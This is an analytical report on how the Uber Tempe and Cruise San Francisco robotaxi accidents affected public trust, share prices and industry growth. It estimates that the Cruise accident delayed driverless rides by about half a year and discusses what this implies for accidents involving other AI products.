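American drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis between 2019 and 2025, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), which draws on surveys of about 1,800 to 2,200 drivers a year. Trust in the two highest levels of automation also fell, while trust in driver assistance rose. The foundation tested for a trend across all seven years, so its result cannot be attributed to an accident partway through. It suggests that news of robotaxis passing stopped school buses and driving through police scenes may have raised doubts. Its robotaxi question is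 also about Level 5 cars, which can drive themselves anywhere at any time and which no company offers.

### Social media posts

Studies of social media can measure opinion much closer to the day of a crash than a yearly survey can. For *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology* (2021), Penmetsa, Sheinidashtegol and colleagues collected 1.7 million tweets from the 15 days before and after the Uber and Tesla crashes of March 2018. They searched for five keywords and used software to score how positive or negative each tweet was.

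| Tweets about | Negative before | Negative after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving or autonomous technology | 14% | 46% | +32 points |
| Uber | 19% | 30% | +11 points |

This study has a true baseline from before the crash, and the effect is about three times the rise in AAA's survey, but it measures negative wording in tweets, which is not the same as opinion. A tweet that only reports a death will often count as negative because it contains words such as "killed", so part of the increase reflects what people were tweeting about rather than what they thought of it. Different people were also probably tweeting about self-driving cars before and after the crash. The Uber and Tesla crashes were so close together that the study cannot separate their effects.

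*YouTube AV 50K* (2018), a study of comments under videos about automated cars, also measured opinion before the Uber accident. It scored comments from −1 (extremely negative) to 1 (extremely positive). Scores peaked in February 2018, dropped dramatically in March and had risen again by the time the study was published that summer. The study describes this as the destruction and rebuilding of public trust, but AAA found no such recovery by the following January. Commenters may have moved on to other videos, while people AAA asked directly were still afraid. The study also acknowledges that its scoring software was imperfect.

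In *Navigating autonomous vehicle crashes*, Testa, Ciacci and colleagues examined Cruise's posts on X about its accident and the replies to them. Replies were more positive, expressing emotions such as trust, when Cruise's message suited the stage of the crisis and how much the public blamed the company at the time. The study is about public relations and doesn't measure whether the accident changed opinion. People who reply to a robotaxi company's posts are also an unrepresentative sample of the public. The positive replies did not help Cruise with the DMV, which was angry about what the company had left out.

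### Who gets the blame

An accident might do less harm to the technology if people blame a human for it. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described imaginary cases in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian, and asked participants how much to blame each. When only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

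The Tempe crash was a case of the second kind, since the software failed to recognize Herzberg and the safety driver was watching a television show. The aftermath fits the experiment fairly well. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber, and the NTSB put her inattention first among the causes. The parallel is loose, however, because prosecutors and investigators have their own standards. AAA's results suggest that blaming the driver did little to reassure people about riding in driverless cars.

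Nobody was in the Cruise car, and the human driver of the Nissan had caused the accident and fled. In *Public perception and autonomous vehicle liability*, De Freitas, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied accidents involving automated cars that were not at fault. Participants held the car's maker more liable than they held a human driver in the same position, because they more readily imagined what the automated car could have done differently. If this carries over to real accidents, Cruise would have been given some blame for the first impact regardless, even though the Nissan threw the woman into the car's path. The findings apply less to the dragging, which was the Cruise car's fault.

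A company with a good record also risks being blamed for another company's crash. Negative tweets rose much more for self-driving technology in general than for Uber, which suggests that people did not treat the crash as only Uber's problem. But most tweets about Uber were probably about ordinary rides and food deliveries, which would have diluted any reaction to the crash. The answers to AAA's question also suggest that the reaction spreads beyond one company, because the question asks about self-driving cars in general and the answers still changed after one company's crash.

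By contrast, a 2021 Morning Consult poll found no drop in trust in autonomous vehicles after respondents were told about Tesla's crashes and a federal investigation of Autopilot. The poll asked about trust before and after giving this information, and the share who trusted the vehicles rose by one point, within the margin of error, according to a passage quoted in Ohio State University's *Nearly Half the Public Thinks Autonomous Vehicles Are Less Safe Than Normal*. This is a weak test because many respondents had presumably heard about the crashes already, and people tend to repeat an answer they gave a few minutes earlier.

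### Share prices

Economists often use an event study to measure how investors react to news. They first look at how a company's shares usually move with the market, then work out how the shares should have moved on the day of the news. The difference is called the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual daily return when the market is flat, and β is how strongly the share follows the market. Suppose α is zero and β is 1.2. If the market rises 1%, the share should rise 1.2%. If the share falls 1% instead, its abnormal return is −2.2%. Economists usually add up the abnormal returns over a few days and check whether the total is larger than the share's ordinary ups and downs.

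Share-price studies are badly suited to these two accidents. Uber did not sell shares to the public until May 2019, so it had no daily share price to study in March 2018. Its competitors had one, but the Tempe crash happened on a Sunday, and technology shares fell sharply the next day because of the Facebook and Cambridge Analytica scandal, which makes any effect of the crash hard to isolate.

Cruise was not publicly traded, so an event study would have to use GM's share price. The effect of the DMV's suspension on October 24, 2023 would be hard to isolate. On the same day, GM published its quarterly results and withdrew its profit forecast because of a strike, which then spread to one of its most important factories. The bad news about Cruise also came out over several weeks, so investors could not react to all of it on one day.

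Even a clear result for GM's share price would be hard to interpret. Cruise was losing billions of dollars a year, and some shareholders may have been pleased if they thought GM would spend less on it. GM's shares could therefore have risen because investors expected a long delay.

Alphabet is so large that an event study of its share price would probably fail to detect even a serious effect on Waymo. In February 2026, investors valued Waymo at $126 billion, about 3% of Alphabet's value. If a competitor's accident cut Waymo's value by a tenth, Alphabet's shares would fall by only 0.3%, which is less than they often move on a day without news.

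### Whether fear slowed the companies

After the Tempe crash, Uber's self-driving cars were off public roads for nine months and carried no passengers when they returned, so fear could not have reduced their ridership. Waymo could have lost riders to fear after the Cruise accident, but it had a waiting list in San Francisco for the next eight months, until June 2024, so losing some would hardly have mattered.

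Stated comfort has had little relation to ridership since then. J.D. Power's index was 39 in August 2024, when Waymo was giving about 100,000 rides a week. *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled as Safety Concerns and Trust Gaps* (2026) reports that the index was still 39 in April 2026. By then, Waymo was giving at least four times as many rides a week.

This is possible because a robotaxi company needs only a small minority of the public as customers. In a February 2026 Pew survey of 5,119 American adults, 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, and only 7% said they would be very or extremely comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). But 7% of American adults is about 19 million people. If each of them took one ride every nine months, they would account for all of Waymo's rides at this autumn's rate of half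 a million a week.

Many people who are willing to ride have never had the chance. *America meets the self-driving car*, by Batur and Pendyala, surveyed 8,567 adults in early 2026. About 25% said they would feel comfortable riding alone in a driverless car, but only 7% had ridden in one. Among those who had, 72% were comfortable, compared with 21% of the rest. This gap doesn't show how much a ride would change nervous people's minds. Riding may reassure people, as companies often point out, but nervous people are also much less likely to get in.

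Los Angeles is less encouraging for the companies. Waymo has more than 900 cars there, but a survey of 1,280 county residents between February and May 2026 found that only 5% had recently used a driverless ride service and that most doubted its safety (*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026)). Waymo serves only part of the large county, so distance explains some of the low use, and fear may explain some too. Fear could matter more now that Waymo has spare cars and needs customers beyond the enthusiasts, though Broderick (2026), in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, reports that the public may be becoming more open to them.

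Fear could more plausibly have delayed driverless cars through politics, because people who never take a robotaxi still share the road with them. In April 2018, 63% of American adults told AAA that they would feel less safe walking or cycling near a self-driving car. Senators opposed to the AV START Act cited Herzberg's death, and public fear would have helped their case. But fear did not stop California, the state that mattered most, from opening its roads to cars with nobody inside in the same month as AAA's survey.

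The public seems to want supervision. Three-quarters of the people in Batur and Pendyala's survey thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transportation, and those who had ridden in a driverless car were just as likely to think so. In a June 2026 poll covered by Ardary (2026) in *Poll*, Texans supported self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies. California's 2026 regulations are roughly what voters with these views would ask for, and they have delayed companies very little so far.

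Investors do not seem to have cared much about the polls. Toyota, Denso and SoftBank agreed to put $1 billion into Uber's self-driving unit three months after AAA found that 71% of drivers were afraid. Waymo raised $16 billion in the same month that Pew found 71% of Americans uncomfortable. These investors were betting on what people would do years later, and they may have expected the fear to fade once the cars were common. Investors might have been more nervous about smaller startups, but the polls did not measure this.

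## How long the accidents delayed the industry, and what carries over to other AI

When a robotaxi company stops operating, the public gets fewer driverless rides until other companies have grown enough to replace it. The length of this delay depends mainly on the company's share of rides and how fast its competitors are growing. A short formula gives a rough estimate from these two numbers.

### A formula for the delay

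Suppose the company that stops had supplied a share s of all driverless rides, and the remaining companies double their rides every T months. They start with 1 − s of the old total, so they must multiply their rides by 1/(1 − s) to make up the loss:

delay in months = T × log2(1/(1 − s))

The logarithm is the number of doublings the other companies need. With T = 8, if the company supplied a third of all rides, the others must grow by half, which takes just under 0.6 of a doubling, or 4.7 months. If it supplied half, they must double once, which takes 8 months.

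If the stopped company would have grown as fast as its competitors, the result also measures how far the industry falls behind where it would have been. The industry always has a fraction 1 − s of the rides it would have had, so it reaches every later milestone the same number of months late.

### Cruise's share and Waymo's growth

Cruise and Waymo supplied practically all American driverless rides in 2023, but different measures give very different values for Cruise's share.

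| Measure | Cruise | Waymo | Cruise's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides a week, at Cruise's peak | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| Rides a week, after Cruise halved its fleet | 5,000 (assumed) | 12,800 | 28% |
| All driverless miles up to early September 2023 | 5 million | 5 million | 50% |
| Cars in California's test program, 2023 | 510 | 438 | 54% |
| Driverless test miles in California, 2023 | 2.1 million | 1.2 million | 63% |

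Cruise co-founder Dan Kan mentioned the peak of 10,000 rides when he resigned, according to *Kyle Vogt resigns from robotaxi company Cruise* (Wessling, 2023). Waymo announced the same number in August 2023, according to *Waymo is growing exponentially* (Lee, 2024). The total mileage comes from Guinness World Records' *Greatest aggregate distance driven by an autonomous vehicle fleet*, the car counts from The Robot Report, and the 63% from Insurance Journal's *Driverless Cars Covered 5x More Test Miles in California in 2023* (2024).

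The 28% is a guess at Cruise's share of rides just before the accident. Cruise had agreed in August to halve its San Francisco fleet (Fortune, 2023), so the table assumes that its rides halved too and compares them with Waymo's paid trips in California that October. Cruise did not have to cut its fleet in other cities, so its real share may have been higher. But including Waymo's rides in Phoenix, which the table leaves out, would lower Cruise's share.

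Counting miles probably overstates how much service Cruise provided. The company was driving more than a million driverless miles a month in 2023, according to GM Authority's *GM's Cruise Racks Up 4 Million Driverless Miles*. At 10,000 rides a week, that is about 23 miles per ride. Waymo's cars drove fewer than six miles per ride in California that December, according to state filings compiled by Platform Aeronaut. Cruise's miles included tests, which explains some of the difference, but its cars must also have driven around empty a lot. A share between 28% and 50% therefore seems more realistic than 63%.

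Waymo's doubling time is also uncertain, because its growth was uneven. Its national rides grew fivefold in the nine months to May 2024, as Lee notes, which means they doubled about every four months. Its California trips also doubled about every four months in 2024. From August 2023 to December 2025, those trips grew an average of 15% a month, doubling every five months. But in the six months after the Cruise accident, from October 2023 to April 2024, they rose only from 56,499 to 92,002 a month, a rate that would double them in eight and a half months.

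The table shows the delay in months for each combination.

| Waymo's rides double every | Cruise had 28% | Cruise had 50% | Cruise had 63% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.9 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| 5 months | 2.4 | 5.0 | 7.2 |
| 8.5 months | 4.0 | 8.5 | 12.2 |

A range of two to twelve months is too wide to be much use, but Waymo's actual trip counts narrow it because they remove the need to assume steady growth. If Cruise had supplied half of California's rides in October 2023, the two companies together would have given about 113,000 that month. Waymo passed that number on its own in May 2024, seven months later. If Cruise's share had been 63%, Waymo would have taken until June to pass the combined total. With a 28% share, it would have taken until March, though it came within 2% in January. These counts appear reliable, since KTVU's *Waymo ridership skyrocketed in SF this year* reported matching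 numbers for January and August 2024 from San Francisco's county transportation authority.

Total paid travel provides another check, which does not depend on Cruise's share. Our World in Data adds up how far paying passengers traveled in California's driverless taxis, counting both companies until Cruise stopped. The total stayed below half a million miles a month until mid-2024. In May 2024, Waymo's passengers alone traveled about 563,000 miles, more than the two companies' combined total in any earlier month. By this measure, California needed at most about seven months to recover. The measure excludes free rides, which Cruise also gave.

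The Cruise accident therefore probably delayed the growth of driverless rides in California by about five to seven months. The delay was longer in Austin and Houston, where Cruise had been running driverless cars. At the end of 2024, Waymo's three service areas were all in Arizona and California, so Texans had no driverless rides for over a year.

### What the formula leaves out

Some of Cruise's riders and engineers moved to its competitors, which should have shortened the delay. The riders cannot have helped much at first, because more than 100,000 people were already on Waymo's San Francisco waiting list in August 2023, according to Waymo (2023). Once Waymo had enough cars, it could serve Cruise's former customers too. A Detroit News car critic who visited in November 2024 found that Waymo had quickly filled the gap (Payne, 2024, *As Cruise reboots, Waymo robotaxis are everywhere in Frisco*).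 The engineers' contribution is harder to judge, because nobody outside the companies knows how many moved or what they worked on.

The accident may also have lengthened the delay by making Waymo more cautious. Waymo's California trips hardly grew that winter, going from 72,595 in December to 74,233 in February. If Waymo had grown from October at its average 2024 pace, it would have made up for the loss of half the market by late February instead of May. The accident therefore accounts for those nearly three months only if it caused the slow growth. If something else did, such as a shortage of cars, the accident caused a delay of closer to four months.

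Lost investment could also lengthen the delay, but the effect would take years to appear. The companies most likely to lose funding were small startups that had no service and carried almost no passengers in 2023. If GM's failure scared off their investors, the public would miss the services these startups might have opened in 2026 or later.

The loss of a major competitor is the hardest effect to estimate. Waymo's growth has slowed. Its California trips rose by only about a third between September 2025 and June 2026, according to filings collected by Platform Aeronaut, and at that rate they double about every 22 months. The industry would therefore be about seven months behind if Cruise would have had a fifth of the market by now, and about 22 months behind if it would still have matched Waymo. The larger estimate is hard to believe, because Cruise depended on GM's money and Waymo on Alphabet's,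 and because Waymo had spare cars and now serves many people who would otherwise have used Cruise. But Cruise might also have forced Waymo to cut fares or open in more cities, which would have made the whole market larger.

A reasonable estimate is therefore that the Cruise accident delayed driverless rides in the United States by half a year. A delay of less than two months or more than a year and a half would be surprising.

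### The Tempe accident

The formula doesn't work for the 2018 crash. Uber sold no driverless rides, so its share was zero and the formula gives a delay of zero months. It would give zero however badly the crash had damaged the industry, because no company had a driverless service for the public to lose.

Launch dates are the best substitute for a direct measure of the delay. Uber never opened the service it had planned for December 2018, and Waymo met its own date that month only by keeping safety drivers in the cars. The gap between a promised date and the real one is the longest delay an accident could have caused. It is usually far longer than the delay the accident did cause, because companies were already missing dates before Herzberg died. Sebastian Thrun, who founded Google's self-driving project, predicted in 2011 that driverless cars would be on sale within five years, according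 to *The Promise of the Driverless Future*. That deadline passed in 2016, two years before the Tempe crash.

Forecasts by people in the industry show how much dates slip without a notorious accident. The consulting firm McKinsey surveys industry leaders every two years about when they expect each kind of automated driving. Between 2021 and the summer of 2023, their dates moved back by two to three years on average, according to McKinsey's *Autonomous vehicles moving forward*. The survey took place before the Cruise accident. Between 2023 and 2025, a period that included the accident and the end of Cruise, the dates moved back by only one to two years, and the date for large-scale robotaxis around the world moved from 2029 to 2030, according to McKinsey's *Where to next?*. (The earlier article gives the 2023 forecast as "by 2030", so even that one-year slip may be partly a matter of rounding.)

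These surveys are weak evidence about any one country, and McKinsey may not have asked the same people each time. But if experts routinely push their forecasts back by about a year for every year that passes, a crash isn't needed to explain a slip of two or three years after 2018. The experts also gave other reasons. In 2023 about 60% named regulation as the biggest obstacle, and in 2025 their main complaint was cost.

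Crooked Timber's *Driving across the uncanny valley* concludes, by contrast, that a few well-known deaths slowed the industry enough to make the blog's own earlier predictions wrong. It cites a news report that blamed missed deadlines mostly on those deaths. But all but one of them involved Teslas on Autopilot, which Tesla went on selling. The deaths seem unlikely to have delayed Waymo or Cruise by years, since Uber's crash, the only one involving a test car, led most rivals to pause for a few days or not at all.

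The Tempe crash probably delayed driverless services by a few months at most. The main reason to suspect a longer delay is that Waymo held California's only driverless testing permit in 2019 and did not use it. If Waymo was waiting because of Herzberg's death, the crash could have delayed the industry by a year.

### What experts expected after the Cruise accident

Several writers predicted the effect of the Cruise accident at the time, but none gave a number of months. In 2024 Koopman expected it to have lasting effects on the whole industry, which he described as "still wrestling with the aftermath". If he meant that there would be fewer rides, he was wrong about California, where ridership had recovered by the middle of that year. His prediction is more convincing if it is about the industry's structure. Waymo has had no competitor offering paid rides in California since the accident,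 and the state's regulators can now restrict part of a company's service, a power that would have been useful in 2023.

A much gloomier forecast proved wrong within a year. In Tech Brew's *Cruise's setbacks reflect challenges in the AV sector* (2023), Daniel Langkilde, whose company Kognic helps carmakers manage sensor data, predicted that robotaxis would serve "a handful of people in California for a number of years." In December 2024, Waymo reported 814,602 passengers in California in a single month, counting repeat customers each time. Kognic sells to carmakers that were moving toward driver assistance, which may have influenced Langkilde's view, but many others in the industry were also pessimistic that winter.

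The Financial Times columnist Richard Waters came closer, arguing that the industry could avoid a delay of several years after the 2023 accident if Cruise and the other robotaxi companies responded quickly and showed that they had learned from it (Waters (2023), in *Cruise’s driverless car accident underlines the risks of AI*). Cruise did not act quickly enough to save itself, but robotaxis recovered anyway, so Waters seems to have overestimated how much the industry depended on Cruise.

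Reuters' *Explainer-GM-owned Cruise’s wrong turn could slow robotaxi push* warned that American operators could face more scrutiny from regulators. They did, but California's new rules took two and a half years to arrive and have delayed companies very little. After GM gave up on robotaxis, Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Story of Cruise and How Its Loss Impacts the Robotaxi Industry* called the exit a "massive loss" for the industry but rejected the idea that it was the beginning of the end. An estimated delay of half a year is consistent with that judgment.

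### Driverless cars as a guide to other AI

Some writers use these accidents to predict what would happen if another kind of AI system caused a notorious accident. Driverless cars are an obvious precedent because they are among the few AI products that have killed a bystander, and there is now a long record of how companies, regulators and customers responded.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay arguing that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did, makes the most developed case that poor safety helped cause driverless car programs to fail. Waymo had a strong reputation for safety and became the market leader. Cruise expanded more aggressively and had a worse safety record, Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and both programs failed. Tesla, too, had been aggressive and was facing lawsuits. The essay also concludes that the threat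 of losing a permit kept companies careful. If other AI markets work the same way, an accident will mostly hurt the company responsible, and careful competitors will take its place.

The Cruise case supports this fairly well. Cruise lost a year to the suspension while Waymo pulled ahead, and the industry as a whole recovered in months. Uber is a weaker example, because its cars were far behind Waymo's before the crash and the pandemic later cut off its money. Four companies are also a small sample. Lyft sold its unit and Ford closed Argo without a notorious accident, so a good safety record was clearly not enough to succeed. Tesla has a reputation for being aggressive and is still running robotaxis.

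People may also react to failures of other AI much as they react to failures of driverless cars. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* describes the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, when stalled Waymos appeared on social media and the local news and a city supervisor called for a hearing. Human drivers kill people every day, and those deaths get much less attention. If people judge all kinds of machines more harshly than humans, a medical or financial AI system that makes fewer mistakes than a professional could still cause a scandal with one bad mistake.

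Interconnects' *Cruise's collisions and adapting to AI*, written after a Cruise car hit a fire truck in August 2023, describes driverless cars as an early example of the problems every AI product will have once large numbers of ordinary people encounter it. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* warns that complicated software is full of errors and cites a longer list of crashes, including a Pony.ai car that hit a sign, a TuSimple truck that hit a concrete barrier, and a Cruise car that stopped in the middle of a left turn. Most people have never heard of these three, and none noticeably delayed the industry. Tempe and San Francisco were the two worst cases, so predicting the effect of an AI accident from them alone would greatly overstate the delay a typical failure causes.

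### Objections to the comparison

Other AI systems differ from driverless cars in ways that could make the delay either shorter or longer.

Most AI products do not need a permit. California could stop Cruise's driverless cars in a day because the company needed the state's permission to run them. To stop a chatbot or a coding tool, a government would usually have to show that the company had broken a law, or pass a new one, and Congress has tried and failed to pass a law on driverless cars since 2017. This suggests that an accident would delay other AI products for less time. But permits also kept the suspensions narrow, because Arizona and California could each stop one company and had little need to do anything about the others. Without that option, lawmakers who felt they had to act might write rules for every company. Those rules would come later than a suspension and probably last much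 longer.

Harm from a car is easy to see and trace. The public knew within hours which company's car had hit Elaine Herzberg. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay contrasts this with social media, where researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do, and neither customers nor regulators have put much pressure on companies. Many AI harms will be like those of social media. If a chatbot gives thousands of people slightly worse medical advice, there may never be a single accident to react to. This again points to a shorter delay for other AI, but for the bad reason that the harm is harder to notice.

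Tracing harm could have the opposite effect when many products rely on the same AI model. If investigators traced an accident to a fault in the model, every company that had built on it might have to stop at once. The only close parallel among driverless car programs is Nvidia, which supplied chips for Uber's cars and stopped its own tests until it knew more about the crash.

A company can also withdraw a product from the public and continue its research. Uber and Cruise both improved their software while their cars were parked, but they could not test it in traffic. The essay argues that driverless cars took two decades to develop partly because companies had to expand slowly and safely to collect better driving data. Developers of language models can do much more of their work without the public, so withdrawing a product would probably cause a shorter technical delay. The exception would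 be an accident during the research itself, such as a system under development doing serious damage outside the company. Regulators might then want to stop the research, which neither Arizona nor California ever tried to do with driverless cars.

General AI also has more developers and more uses, so the share lost in the formula is smaller and the delay is shorter. If a company with a fifth of the market withdrew its product while its competitors were doubling their business every six months, they would make up the loss in about two months. They might do it faster, because a software customer can often switch in an afternoon, while Cruise's riders had to wait for Waymo to add cars. *Cruise's collisions and adapting to AI* noted in 2023 that language models were already progressing faster than driverless cars, and faster growth shortens the delay further. A scandal over AI in hospitals also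 might not stop anyone from using it to write software.

On the other hand, more developers and more uses mean more chances for accidents. More than five years passed between the Tempe and San Francisco accidents, which gave people time to lose interest in the first. If several AI companies had accidents in the same year, it would be much harder to blame each accident on a single careless company.

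Most of these differences suggest that an accident with one victim and one company clearly to blame would cause a delay shorter than the half year that followed the Cruise accident. Driverless cars are a poor guide to the effects of a much larger disaster, because each of the two accidents hit a single person. Nuclear power may be a better guide. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay notes that nuclear power provoked a backlash in many countries, which is widely thought to have badly limited its use. The essay attributes the backlash partly to the fact that people near a plant bear the danger, which applies less to software. But Waymo could keep driving in 2023 because regulators and customers blamed Cruise. If people blamed a disaster on AI itself, careful companies might have to stop too, and no competitor would be left to make up the loss.
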